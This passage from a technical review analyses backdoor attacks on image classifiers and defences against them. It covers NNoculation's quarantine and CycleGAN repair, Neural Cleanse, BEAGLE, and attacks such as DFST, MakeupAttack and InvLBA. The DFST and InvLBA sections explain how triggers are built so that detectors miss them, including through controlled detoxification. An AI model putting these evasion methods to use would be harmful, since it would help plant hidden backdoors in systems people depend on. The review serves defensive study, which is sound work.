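1. If the two networks agree on a photograph, the system returns their answer.
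2. If they disagree, it returns the repaired network's answer and puts a copy of the photograph in quarantine.
3. Once the quarantine holds 200 photographs, the company trains a CycleGAN on these and 500 clean ones.
4. It runs the generator that turns clean images into quarantined-looking ones over its whole clean set. Each altered photograph keeps the name of the person in the original.
5. It retrains both networks on the clean and altered photographs, puts them back into use and starts a new quarantine.

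The first repair takes tens of minutes. Training the CycleGAN takes about five hours on a single graphics card, but the existing pair of networks can keep working in the meantime.

Before using a CycleGAN, Veldanda and colleagues tried a much simpler method, which was to subtract the average of one set of images from the average of the other, using the quarantined and clean sets. Averaging many faces produces much the same blurred face in both sets, so an object that is always in the same place stands out in the difference. This worked well when the trigger was added to the image at a fixed position, but poorly when the position varied. If a small sticker is equally likely to appear in any of 100 separate places, it covers each place in only 1% of the images, so its mark on the average is a hundred times fainter than if it never moved. A CycleGAN compares individual images with the quarantined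 set and can learn to add a complete sticker wherever it fits.

Veldanda and colleagues claim that a CycleGAN with enough capacity and data should in theory be able to learn any trigger. However, more data would not remove the ambiguity of unpaired sets.

### What the CycleGAN adds

They built nine backdoored networks for their main tests. In the handwritten-digit network, a small pattern raises every answer by one, so a 3 becomes a 4. The CIFAR-10 network responds only when a yellow triangle and a red square appear together. Of the two traffic-sign networks, one responds to a Post-it note in varying positions and the other to Gotham, a photo filter that changes the whole image. Of the four face networks, one responds to sunglasses, one to lipstick, and two to any of lipstick, eyebrow highlighter or sunglasses. In one of these last two, all three triggers produce the same name, and in the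 other each trigger produces a different name. The ninth network sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and responds to a red square.

The table gives percentages at the start, after the first repair and after the second. For networks with three triggers, the attack success rates are listed in the order lipstick, eyebrow highlighter, sunglasses.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy: start | First repair | Second repair | Attack success: start | First repair | Second repair |
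|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on digits | 97.76 | 95.3 | 96.21 | 95.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle with square | 87.71 | 83.6 | 84.14 | 99.9 | 4.36 | 2.31 |
| Post-it note | 95.46 | 92.9 | 93.01 | 99.82 | 13.37 | 0 |
| Gotham filter | 95.08 | 93.26 | 92.3 | 90.06 | 3.28 | 3.24 |
| Sunglasses | 97.89 | 94.18 | 92.03 | 99.98 | 35.22 | 0 |
| Lipstick | 97.19 | 93.99 | 93.15 | 91.51 | 32.34 | 0 |
| Three triggers, one name | 95.84 | 92.81 | 92.37 | 92.2, 92.2, 100 | 36.5, 3.1, 0 | 1.86, 0, 0 |
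| Three triggers, three names | 95.93 | 92.2 | 91.48 | 91.5, 91.4, 100 | 30, 7.1, 13.6 | 0, 0, 1.2 |
| Red square on ImageNet | 71.88 | 69.14 | 68.27 | 100 | 43.45 | 0 |

The CycleGAN stage cut attack success to 0 for the sunglasses (from 35.22%), the lipstick (from 32.34%) and the red square on ImageNet (from 43.45%). It made practically no difference for the photo filter, where the fall from 3.28% to 3.24% amounts to at most five images, given the size of the test set. The researchers also tried a trigger too faint for people to see, on digits and on traffic signs, and there the first repair alone brought attack success to 0.

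The CycleGAN made large gains only against triggers that were visible objects covering part of the image. It would be most valuable against filters and invisible changes, which a person looking through the quarantine might miss, but in those tests the first repair had left it almost nothing to correct. We therefore cannot tell from these results how well it would remove such a trigger if the first repair had failed.

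The second repair also tested whether CycleGAN's hidden signals would leave a retrained classifier vulnerable to the real trigger. The sunglasses network was not, since attack success on images containing the real trigger was 0. But attack success measures only how often the network gives the attacker's chosen name, and a network that gave some third person's name to everyone in sunglasses would also score 0. Veldanda and colleagues do not report how often the repaired networks give the correct name, which would directly test whether label transfer worked.

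Their experiments also leave out an obvious alternative. The company could retrain directly on the 200 quarantined photographs, using the repaired network's answers as labels. Many of those labels would be wrong, but without this comparison we don't know how much of the improvement required a generator.

The repairs lowered clean accuracy by between 1.5 and 5.9 percentage points, with an average of about 3.5 over the eight smaller networks. The sunglasses network lost the most, going from about 2 errors per 100 clean faces to about 8. Most of this loss came from the first repair, which is designed to allow a loss of up to 3 points on the images used to choose the settings.

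### How many attacks the method needs

The main tests assumed that 20% of incoming images contained the trigger. In tests that varied this share for the sunglasses network, attack success after the second repair fell to nearly zero once the share passed about 4%, and the generated faces began to show convincing sunglasses at about 6%.

The accuracies in the table give a rough estimate of what the quarantine would contain, and help to explain why the share matters. After the first repair, the two networks disagreed on about 65% of faces with the sunglasses, because the original almost always gave the attacker's name and the repaired network did so for 35% of them. On clean faces, their accuracies of 97.89% and 94.18% imply that they disagreed on between 3.7% and 7.9%, depending on how many photographs both got wrong.

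| Share of incoming faces with sunglasses | Sunglasses faces quarantined per 1,000 inputs | Clean faces quarantined per 1,000 inputs | Share of quarantine with sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 130 | 30–63 | 67–81% |
| 4% | 26 | 36–76 | 25–42% |
| 2% | 13 | 36–78 | 14–26% |

At 20%, most of the quarantined images show the trigger that the CycleGAN is supposed to learn, but at 2%, most are clean photographs that are hard for one of the networks to classify, perhaps because they are dark or blurred. A generator trained on that set can fool the discriminator by darkening faces slightly and adding sunglasses only occasionally.

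By the same figures, some attacks would succeed before the second repair could begin. At 20%, the quarantine would reach 200 photographs after roughly 1,000 to 1,300 inputs. Those inputs would include 200 to 250 people in the sunglasses, and the system would accept 70 to 90 of them under the attacker's chosen name. More would get through during the five hours of training.

Veldanda and colleagues argue that an attacker who uses the trigger often lets the defender learn it, while one who uses it rarely affects only a small share of the inputs. This argument is good when the damage grows with the number of errors, as it might for a system that sorts photographs. It's much weaker for a system that unlocks a door, because an intruder may need to get in only once.

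### Dependence on the first repair and the clean images

If the first repair fails completely, both networks give the attacker's answer and the triggered inputs never reach the quarantine. The researchers tested a nearly failed first repair by leaving out the noise and the higher learning rate, which left attack success at 98.14% for the sunglasses, 89.91% for lipstick and 98.34% for the Post-it note. After the second repair, the rates fell to 4.82%, 14.52% and 74.54%.

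They conclude that the second repair works even when the first does little. The sunglasses result supports this, but the Post-it note result does not. With the Post-it note, the two networks disagreed on only about 1.5% of triggered signs, or about three signs per 1,000 inputs when 20% of the inputs carry the trigger. The network kept most of its backdoor even after the full second round of retraining, so the improvement in the main tests probably came from the content of the generated images and not just from more training.

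Attack success also ended higher when there was less clean data. For the sunglasses, it ended at 0% with all nine photographs per person, 2.31% with three quarters of them, 11.12% with half and 33.71% with a quarter, or about two per person. With a quarter, clean accuracy was 85.58%, more than 12 points below the original network's.

Having fewer clean photographs makes both repairs less effective. With a quarter of the set, the first repair left attack success at 87.37% for the sunglasses trigger, so fewer sunglasses faces would have reached the quarantine. The generator also had fewer named faces to alter. The shortage mattered less for other triggers. With a quarter of the clean data, attack success ended at 3.84% for lipstick and 5.19% for the Post-it note. For the red square on ImageNet, it still ended at 0, with about six clean images per class. A uniform square is probably much easier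 to learn from a few examples than sunglasses that have to fit each face.

### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who expects the first repair can add noise to the training images in advance, so that the backdoor survives noisy retraining. Veldanda and colleagues built versions of eight of their networks this way. For the network that responds to the triangle and square, the added noise raised the attack success rate after the first repair from 4.36% to 25.51%, but the second repair reduced it to 1.88%. For the network that responds to the sunglasses, the added noise lowered the rate after the first repair from 35.22% to 19.8%. None of the eight networks had a final rate above 3.5%.

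An attacker might also plant several triggers and hold one back. In a test of this strategy, the attacker first used lipstick and eyebrow highlighter, then switched to sunglasses after the company had repaired the network. The first round of repair with a CycleGAN disabled the two triggers in use. It also lowered the sunglasses' success rate from 13.77% to 6.67%, although no sunglasses had appeared in the quarantine. A second round lowered that rate to 0%.

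Neither attacker interfered with the quarantine, and the researchers leave more advanced attacks to future work. Someone who can submit photographs to the system could dilute the triggered images with many harmless but confusing ones, such as faces with unusual lighting. Going by the estimates above, this could work, because a face without the trigger counts towards the 200 just as much as a face with it. An attacker might also change the network's weights after training, which Veldanda and colleagues list among the cases they did not cover.

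### Searching for triggers without any attack samples

Most earlier defences try to find the trigger before the classifier is used, with nothing but the network and some clean images. The best-known method comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. For each class $c^*$ that an attacker might have chosen, it looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that turn clean images into that class while covering as little of the image as possible:

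$$\min_{m,p}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,c^*\big)+\sigma\sum m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its output is from $c^*$, and $\sigma$ sets the penalty for a large mask. Every class has some large pattern that makes the classifier output it. For example, pasting a cat over a photograph makes most classifiers output "cat". A class that needs only an exceptionally small pattern is therefore suspicious.

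Neural Cleanse's search assumes that the trigger is a small patch. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested it on sets of 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks, where guessing would be right half the time. It classified 88% of the networks correctly when the trigger was a patch, but only 55% and 45% when it was one of two photo filters, and 65% when it was a slight warping of the image. In the experiments by Veldanda and colleagues, Neural Cleanse identified the attacker's target class for only two of eight networks. Even when given the right class for the sunglasses network, it recovered fragments that looked little like the sunglasses, and retraining with those fragments left attack success at 38.09%.

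NNoculation's final result on that network was 0, but it had 200 inputs from actual use and Neural Cleanse had none. NNoculation's first repair is a fairer comparison because it also uses only clean images. It left 35.22%, and its clean accuracy was 94.18%, compared with 95.74% for Neural Cleanse.

Retraining a network on a single recovered trigger may also miss the one the attacker uses, because a network that learns one trigger evidently learns a family of them. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a 3 by 3 pixel trigger in a network, ran the search repeatedly from different starting points, and found a different pattern nearly every time. Many of these patterns activated the backdoor more reliably than the attacker's own. In one case, a network with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the same checkerboard with black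 and white swapped.

Qiao and colleagues therefore train a generator to produce the whole family. An ordinary GAN can't do this, because it needs examples to imitate and the defender has none. The defender can, however, test any proposed trigger on the network. Let $F(t)$ be the average probability that the network assigns to the target class when trigger $t$ is on a clean image. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into triggers, and training minimises

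$$\max\big(0,\;\beta-F(G(z))\big)-\alpha\,\hat{h}(G),$$

where $\hat{h}(G)$ estimates the entropy of the generator's output, a measure of how varied its triggers are. With $\beta=0.8$, a trigger that scores 0.6 incurs a penalty of 0.2, while one that scores 0.9 incurs none. Above the threshold, the generator can lower the loss only by producing more variety. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two terms: too small a value gives a handful of near-identical triggers, and too large a value gives many that don't work. The researchers train several generators with different thresholds, since a lower $\beta$ admits a wider range of triggers.

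They repeat the search for every class to identify the attacker's target. On CIFAR-10, the generated triggers succeeded more than 94.3% of the time for the true target and less than 5.8% for any other class. To repair the network, they place generated triggers on a small share of clean images and retrain it with the correct labels, much as NNoculation does.

They tested 51 black-and-white triggers, which represent all 512 possible 3 by 3 patterns if rotations, reflections and swaps of black and white count as the same. The attack success rate was between 92.3% and 99.8% before the repair. With $\beta=0.9$, it averaged 3.4% after the repair, close to the 2.4% they got by retraining with the attacker's actual trigger. The highest rate in any run was 5.9%, compared with more than 51% when they used a single recovered trigger.

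This method has a big advantage over NNoculation because it doesn't have to wait for attacks to succeed. But the defender must know the size of the trigger. The search is also harder for larger triggers. A 3 by 3 colour patch has only 27 values to search over, while sunglasses have thousands, and their position and shape vary with the face. When Veldanda and colleagues applied the method to the sunglasses network and supplied the target class, attack success fell to 1.88%, but clean accuracy also fell, to 77.64%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also calls the known size a strong assumption, and credits the CycleGAN approach with handling triggers of various patterns and sizes.

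### Using a few labelled attack samples

*BEAGLE*, like NNoculation, starts from real attack inputs, but needs only ten for each network. Cheng and colleagues also use about 100 clean images and a GAN pretrained on a large, general collection of photographs. Their method separates each attack image into a clean image and a trigger. It removes a rough guess at the trigger from the attack image, then uses the GAN to turn the result into a natural-looking picture. Comparing this picture with the attack image gives a better estimate of the trigger, and the process repeats.

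In each round, the method also checks that the trigger works on other clean images and that the network assigns the cleaned picture to its true class. These checks, which NNoculation lacks, help rule out a wrong separation in which the person changes along with the sunglasses. They require someone to supply the true class of every attack sample and the attacker's target class.

The recovered triggers succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 45% for Februus, an earlier method that cuts out the suspicious area and fills it in. Naming the people in ten photographs also takes far less work than naming those in 200. *BEAGLE* might well be the better choice for the face company if someone could recognise ten of the people and confirm that all ten photographs contained the trigger.

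### Whether removing the trigger removes the backdoor

All these repairs retrain a network on triggered images with correct labels. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) tested the best case for this approach, in which the defender knows the attacker's exact trigger. Retraining reduced the success rate of most triggers to about chance. The main exception was a kind of trigger that changes from image to image, which retraining did not fully remove.

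They then looked for other changes to the image that would still make the network choose the attacker's target class. They measured the average shift the trigger causes in the network's internal representation of an image, then adjusted each image's pixels so that its representation moved in the same direction and the network chose the target class. These changes often still worked after retraining. On CIFAR-10, two other kinds of repair had reduced the original triggers' success rate to between 7% and 21%, but the new changes succeeded between 63% and 87% of the time after the same repairs.

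Qiao and colleagues had already found that small variations of a trigger can work. The newer attack allows much larger changes, of up to 32 levels out of 255 in every pixel. Ordinary networks are often vulnerable to changes of that size too, so a high success rate alone is not evidence that a backdoor remains. Abad, Franch and colleagues acknowledge this, and measure the internal direction to distinguish a remaining backdoor from ordinary vulnerability. But they deliberately steer the attack in that direction, so it will tend to follow it, which makes the test less convincing than they suggest.

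The calculated changes are also harder to use in practice, because they require access to the network and a separate calculation for every image, while anyone can put on a pair of sunglasses. A repair that stops the sunglasses but not the calculated changes is therefore still useful to the face company. But an attack success rate of 0 for one trigger doesn't prove that the network is as safe as one that never had a backdoor.

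### How NNoculation compares with current standards

Researchers have become stricter about evidence for a defence. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. By its count, 73% of the defences were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported running time.

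By these measures NNoculation did well for 2021. Its tests covered five datasets, including ImageNet, and two kinds of adaptive attacker, and Veldanda and colleagues reported the running time. The ImageNet result is particularly welcome because many defences fail at that scale. Abad, Krček and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with a selection of published defences, and only Metasift removed backdoors from ImageNet networks while keeping clean accuracy high. They used each defence's default settings, which probably made some look worse than they are. They did not test NNoculation, and its own ImageNet evidence consists of one network with one conspicuous trigger.

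The review also recommends repeating every experiment. Over ten runs of the same test, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences. Veldanda and colleagues give single figures, so it is unclear how often attack success on the sunglasses network would end at 0 rather than several per cent. Some variation is likely, because CycleGAN training starts from random values and the quarantine depends on which inputs arrive.

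Another recommendation is to test defences on networks that have no backdoor, which NNoculation's published tests do not cover. A company that downloads a network can't know whether anyone has tampered with it, and most such networks are presumably harmless. The first repair would still lower clean accuracy by about 3 points. The original and repaired networks would then disagree only on difficult clean photographs, which would gradually fill the quarantine. After collecting 200 of them, the company would train a CycleGAN to add a trigger that does not exist.

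## Planting a backdoor with an image translator

An attacker can also use a CycleGAN to create a trigger. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained one to give photographs the look of a sunset, then planted a backdoor, or "trojan", that responds to that look. In this attack, called DFST, the attacker trains the classifier, publishes it for others to download and keeps the generator secret. The attacker can then run almost any picture through the generator and get the answer of their choice from the classifier.

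The face company and the attacker in DFST both train a CycleGAN on two unmatched sets of images without class labels. The company has to work out an unknown corruption from whatever samples it receives, whereas the attacker chooses the corruption by choosing the second set of images.

### A trigger that differs from image to image

The CycleGAN learns from 250 sunset pictures from a public weather dataset and a tenth of the victim's training images in each class. The sunset pictures have no class labels, and most could not have any because they show evening skies rather than traffic signs. They are examples of a style, not corrupted versions of the classifier's usual inputs.

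The ambiguity of unpaired data matters much less to this attacker than to a defender. A defender's generator has to reproduce somebody else's trigger, but the attacker uses the same generator to poison the training set and later to make the attack images, so whatever the generator does to an image is the trigger. If it adds something that real sunsets lack, such as the faint signals that CycleGANs hide in their output, the classifier can learn to respond to that too. Cheng and colleagues do not report whether a photograph taken at a real sunset sets off the backdoor. The attacker would presumably prefer that it didn't, because people would soon notice a road-sign classifier that failed every evening.

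Let $T$ be the function that adds the trigger to a clean image $x$. Cheng and colleagues define a feature-space trojan as one in which the difference between $T(x)$ and $x$ is not constant. The sunset generator qualifies because it changes each scene differently, rather than adding the same faint pattern to every image.

Taken literally, this definition makes even a coloured square in the corner a feature-space trojan, because pasting a fixed patch $p$ through a mask $m$ changes an image $x$ by $m\odot(p-x)$, which depends on $x$. Cheng and colleagues do count existing pixel-based attacks as instances of their definition. In practice, the attacks differ in how complicated $T$ is. A search for a small patch can find a square, and a search for a simple colour formula can find many photo filters, but neither a patch nor a formula of this kind can express everything that a CycleGAN does to a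 picture.

They call a trojan stealthy if the altered image still looks like a natural member of its class, so that a perfect classifier would give the same answer as before. To test this, they ran the original, unpoisoned classifiers on the altered images. Accuracy was 55% to 88% with the sunset trigger, compared with 82% to 97% on clean images. It was 16% to 68% with an Instagram-style filter and 41% to 67% with a fake reflection. The sunset trigger did better than both on eight of the nine classifiers, but accuracy still fell sharply on one of the CIFAR-10 networks, from 91% to 55%. As the researchers point out, the classifiers were not trained on the sunset style, so people may well find the images easier to recognise, but the researchers did not test this with people.

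### The purple shortcut

The obvious way to plant the backdoor is to add sunset versions of some training images, label them with the target class and train as usual. The resulting classifier assigned nearly every sunset image to the target class, but it had learned something much simpler than the sunset style. Any colour filter that made an image purplish had the same effect.

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. If almost all the poisoned images are purplish and few clean ones are, the rule "purplish means the target class" fits the training set well. The loss is then close to its minimum, so further training is unlikely to replace the rule with one that also uses the light and texture of a sunset. The shortcut is bad for the attacker because it strongly affects a few neurons in the network's early layers, and a detector that looks for simple colour changes can reconstruct the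 purple filter from them.

Cheng and colleagues remove such shortcuts with a procedure they call controlled detoxification, which repeats the following cycle.

1. They compare the network's internal activity on clean images and on the sunset versions of the same images. Neurons whose activity rises sharply count as compromised.
2. They train a second, somewhat simpler generative model to make clean images excite those neurons and produce the target class, while leaving the other neurons and the general appearance of the image much as they were. If a purple tint is enough, this model will learn to add a purple tint.
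3. They add its output to the training set with the correct labels and retrain, so that the classifier learns to ignore the tint. The sunset images keep the attacker's label.

The cycle ends when the second model can no longer find a simple change that works, or when the attacker runs out of computing time. In the illustrated example, the first two rounds mostly uncovered colour filters, and the third uncovered a subtler change. On one of the traffic-sign networks, the number of compromised neurons fell from round to round, mainly in the early layers. The number of neurons from which the second model could reconstruct a working trigger fell even faster.

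NNoculation uses the same kind of retraining with transferred labels. Here, the attacker applies it to the easy versions of the trigger and leaves the hard one in place. This retraining can only remove shortcuts that the second model can express, so a failed search doesn't prove that the classifier now depends on the full sunset style. A defender with a more capable search might still find a shortcut that the attacker missed.

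### Results on nine classifiers

The table gives percentages after the initial poisoning and before detoxification, except for the last two columns, which concern detectors. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that needs an unusually small trigger. It reports an anomaly index and flags a network when the index exceeds 2. ABS raises the activity of individual neurons to see which can change the network's answer, then tries to build a small patch or a simple filter from the suspicious ones.

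| Data and network | Clean accuracy: original | Clean accuracy: poisoned | Attack success | Neural Cleanse index | Caught by ABS before detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 91.4 | 91.6 | 97.8 | 1.63 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 92.5 | 93.0 | 98.0 | 1.85 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 98.5 | 1.79 | Yes |
| Traffic signs, NiN | 96.3 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 1.85 | Yes |
| Traffic signs, VGG | 97.3 | 96.6 | 98.9 | 1.53 | Yes |
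| Traffic signs, ResNet32 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 99.9 | 1.92 | No |
| Faces, VGG | 83.1 | 80.7 | 85.2 | 1.44 | No |
| Faces, ResNet50 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 92.0 | 1.80 | No |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 99.0 | 1.31 | No |

The face networks lost about 2.5 points of clean accuracy, but someone who downloads a network has no untouched original to compare it with. The face test also covered only 20 people, and the ImageNet test only 10 classes.

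Neural Cleanse missed all nine networks. The sunset style changes the whole picture, so the pattern that Neural Cleanse reconstructs for the target class is about as large as the pattern for any other class. ABS caught five networks before detoxification and none afterwards. ABS searches for triggers that can be reconstructed from individual neurons, and detoxification removes those triggers, so the failure of ABS is largely expected.

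The third detector, ULP (Universal Litmus Patterns), feeds a network a few specially trained patterns and uses the outputs to judge whether it has a backdoor. Cheng and colleagues trained the patterns on 500 clean and 500 backdoored networks, then tested them on the two face networks and the ImageNet one. ULP missed the backdoor in all three. None of its training examples contained a DFST backdoor, because making enough of them would have taken too many resources, so we can't infer from this result how well ULP would work with suitable examples.

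The backdoor still worked on the six smaller networks after detoxification. Attack success was between 97.0% and 99.9%, and clean accuracy was at most 1.8 points below the original network's. Cheng and colleagues don't give these figures for the face and ImageNet networks.

They then retrained the six networks on clean images and adversarial examples made from them, as a cautious user might. The attack's success rate stayed above 94%. In the same test, the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a simple colour filter fell to as low as 42% on traffic signs. A backdoor triggered by an ordinary watermark stayed above 99%, so surviving this kind of retraining doesn't show that a trigger is subtle.

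The paper also claims that altering the input before classification does not reduce attack success, but its figures contradict this. On the traffic-sign ResNet32, random noise lowered attack success from 99% to 86% in one test and to 71% in a harsher one. Flipping the image or changing its brightness made almost no difference. The noise might destroy faint signals from the CycleGAN that the classifier had learned to use, but it could equally disturb the visible style.

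### How the attack fared against later defences

In 2021, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* described DFST as robust to most defences. DFST has done less well in later results, especially against defences that repair a network without first checking for a backdoor.

One of the better detectors came from the attack's own designers. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng and colleagues tested ABS on 30 clean and 30 DFST networks for CIFAR-10. ABS alone found 6 of the 30 backdoors and classified about 58% of the 60 networks correctly. With *BEAGLE*'s help it found 25 with no false alarms, which raised its accuracy to 92%. *BEAGLE* first learned what kind of change the trigger makes from attack images captured from five other DFST networks, then used this to narrow ABS's search. It can therefore help only after someone has caught the same kind of attack elsewhere.

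The margin was also fairly narrow. The triggers that the improved search reconstructed worked on 96% of images for the backdoored networks and 79% for the clean ones, with the cut-off at 88%. A search flexible enough to reconstruct a sunset style can evidently also find changes that fool a network with no backdoor.

Other detectors have moved away from looking for patches. *UNICORN* (2023) searches for a transformation of the image as well as a pattern. Its tests covered three photo filters and a warping attack but not DFST. According to *BAN* (2024), detectors that search a network's internal features work against most backdoors, but they rely on the backdoor standing out in those features and can miss a plain patch.

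Repairs have done better than most detectors. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, applied nine of them to a CIFAR-10 network on which DFST succeeded every time. Eight cut attack success to between 0% and 22%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of clean images, reduced it to 2.07% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. The exception was fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes, and which left attack success at 93.84%. Fine-pruning also failed against several much simpler attacks in the same tests, so detoxification is probably not why it failed here.

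Plain fine-tuning worked surprisingly well, but *BEAGLE*'s results suggest that defenders shouldn't rely on it. On a different CIFAR-10 network, fine-tuning only reduced DFST's success rate from 99.6% to 42.8%. ANP, which disturbs a network's neurons to find and remove those tied to a backdoor, left a success rate of 20.2% on that network but 3.72% in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Retraining with the triggers that *BEAGLE* recovered left 14.2%, the best result of the four repairs compared but *BEAGLE*'s worst across ten attacks. The two groups used different networks and different amounts of poisoned data, and either difference could explain the gap.

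Xu and colleagues argue that most attacks have the weakness of concentrating the backdoor in a few neurons that respond very strongly to the trigger. Detoxification was meant to prevent this, and it did hide the backdoor from ABS. Hiding a backdoor from a detector that examines neurons individually is evidently easier than making it survive changes to the whole network. Fine-tuning takes little enough effort that someone who downloads a classifier and has some clean images can try it whether or not a detector flags the classifier.

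### Makeup as a trigger

DFST requires control over the whole training process. In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) look for a trigger that works when the attacker can only query the classifier and add poisoned images to its training set. They target face recognition systems, where a patch looks out of place and people notice even small changes to a face. Their generator copies the makeup from a reference photograph onto the face in another photograph. Training the generator does not require photographs of the same person with and without makeup.

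As in CycleGAN, training uses two discriminators and a cycle loss. The cycle loss caused trouble because the generator must also make its images effective as poison. Its output therefore drifts away from ordinary pictures of faces wearing makeup, and translating it back no longer restores the original. Sun and colleagues add a small network that corrects the image before it is translated back. Their generator, unlike DFST's, also gets a rough target for the colours of the lips, skin and eye shadow, which ties the change to the right parts of the face.

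The classifier and generator then take turns training. The classifier learns from the current poisoned images, and the generator learns to make images that the classifier represents more like real photographs of the target person. Sun and colleagues thus adapt the trigger to what the classifier has learned so far, instead of using detoxification, which forces the classifier to learn a subtle trigger. They also use several reference pictures so that the poisoned faces don't form one tight group that a defender could detect.

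They report that the attack works on two face datasets and gets past existing defences without harming normal performance. They describe it as a black-box attack, in which the attacker doesn't see inside the classifier. But the attacker retrieves saved copies of the classifier during training and compares its internal features to adjust the generator. Ordinary query access would provide only the classifier's answers.

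### Backdoors in generated training data

People with few training images increasingly use a generative model to make more, which is called generative data augmentation. An attacker who controls the generation can include poisoned images. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, InvLBA, in which every image keeps its correct label, so checking the labels does not reveal the poisoning. InvLBA alters the internal representation from which Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, produces an image.

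InvLBA adjusts the alteration until a stand-in classifier assigns the resulting images to the target class, whereas DFST imitates a second set of images. With poisoned images making up a fifth of the target class's training data, attack success averaged 71.74% over six datasets, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The best earlier attack in the comparison averaged 25.31% on ordinary images and 18.35% on generated ones. InvLBA's results ranged from 39.91% on a dataset of 196 car models to 98.27% on a reduced CIFAR-10.

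Xiang and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier attacks to how well a clean classifier still recognises the poisoned images. If it recognises them easily, a classifier in training can learn them from their ordinary features without relying much on the trigger. The results on a ten-class set from ImageNet fit this explanation: the clean classifier's confidence in the correct class was 0.33 for poisoned ordinary images and 0.45 for poisoned generated ones. On a set of pet photographs, however, the values were almost the same, at 0.29 and 0.30, although the attack COMBAT fell from 18.08% to 4.40%. InvLBA's value on the ImageNet set was 0.38, which is worse for the attacker than 0.33. It still succeeded far more often than any earlier attack did on ordinary images, so something else must contribute to its success.

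People are unlikely to spot the poisoned images by eye. Twenty people tried to pick the poisoned image out of groups of five and were wrong 80.22% of the time, where guessing would give 80%. Neural Cleanse also missed the backdoor on all three datasets tested. DataElixir, which uses a diffusion model to clean suspicious images, lowered the attack success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the rate stayed above 50% in every case.

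## Learned snow and rain for training traffic-sign classifiers

Snow and rain can make a traffic sign hard to read without any attacker. Engineers may have many labelled clear photographs and some snowy ones that are neither labelled nor matched to clear ones. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train a generator on the two sets and then train the classifier on the most difficult weather that the generator can produce. The snowy photographs are unlabelled corrupted samples because they lack class labels, although the engineers know that they show snow.

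### Training on the worst weather

The generator takes a clear photograph $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$ that sets the weather. Model-based robust training then looks for the classifier parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\Big[\max_{z\in Z} J\big(\theta,\,G(x,z),\,c\big)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the classifier's loss, $c$ is the label of the clear photograph and $Z$ is the set of allowed values of $z$. Suppose the loss on one stop sign is 0.2 with a dusting of snow, 0.9 in a flurry and 2.3 in a blizzard. The inner maximum picks the blizzard, and the outer minimum adjusts the classifier so that it still answers "stop sign".

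If we replace the generator with $G(x,z)=x+z$ and allow only tiny values in $z$, this becomes ordinary adversarial training, which defends against changes like the one to the panda. Then $z$ needs one number for every pixel value, or about 3,000 for a 32-by-32 colour image. Robey and colleagues use a $z$ of two numbers for simple images and eight for more complex ones, so it can alter the image a great deal, but only in ways the generator has learned.

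Searching for the $z$ with the highest loss also makes faulty label transfer more harmful. If some value of $z$ covers the sign completely or turns it into a different sign, the classifier's loss on that image will be high, so the search will tend to find it. Random sampling would include such images only as often as the generator produces them.

### How MUNIT makes many snowy versions of one sign

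CycleGAN always adds the same snow to a given photograph. To vary the weather, Robey and colleagues instead use MUNIT, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*. MUNIT assumes that every image combines content (its spatial structure) with style (how that structure is rendered). The two sets of images have the same kinds of content but different styles.

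To add snow, MUNIT extracts the content of the clear photograph, discards its style, and draws a random style for the snowy set:

$$G(x,z)=R_Y\big(E_X(x),\,z\big),\qquad z\sim N(0,I).$$

$E_X$ is the network that extracts content from clear images, and $R_Y$ is the decoder that builds snowy images from content and style. Every new $z$ gives another snowy version of the same sign. Four kinds of loss train the system:

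- an adversarial loss, as in CycleGAN;
- an image loss, which requires a real image to return to itself after MUNIT splits it into content and style and recombines them;
- a content loss, which requires the content of $G(x,z)$ to match the content extracted from $x$;
- a style loss, which requires a style encoder to recover $z$ from $G(x,z)$.

The style loss prevents the generator from ignoring $z$. Suppose $z$ is a single number and both 0.8 and −0.8 produce the same picture. The style encoder returns the same number in both cases, so its error averages at least 0.8. The generator can lower this loss only by making the two pictures different.

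CycleGAN requires an image translated to another domain and back to match the original. Huang and colleagues prove that strictly enforcing this would force the translator to give only one output for each input. The losses in their model, MUNIT, lead to a weaker requirement. A clear photograph translated to snow and back must match the original only if the decoder is given the photograph's original style when translating it back.

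The design probably limits how random the snow can be. The decoder uses $z$ to rescale its internal feature maps:

$$h\;\mapsto\;\gamma(z)\,\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}+\beta(z).$$

Here $\mu(h)$ and $\sigma(h)$ are the mean and standard deviation of a feature map $h$, and $\gamma(z)$ and $\beta(z)$ are the same at every location. The style encoder also averages over the whole image. So $z$ is well suited to making the snow heavier or brighter, but the details of where it falls have to come from the content of the photograph.

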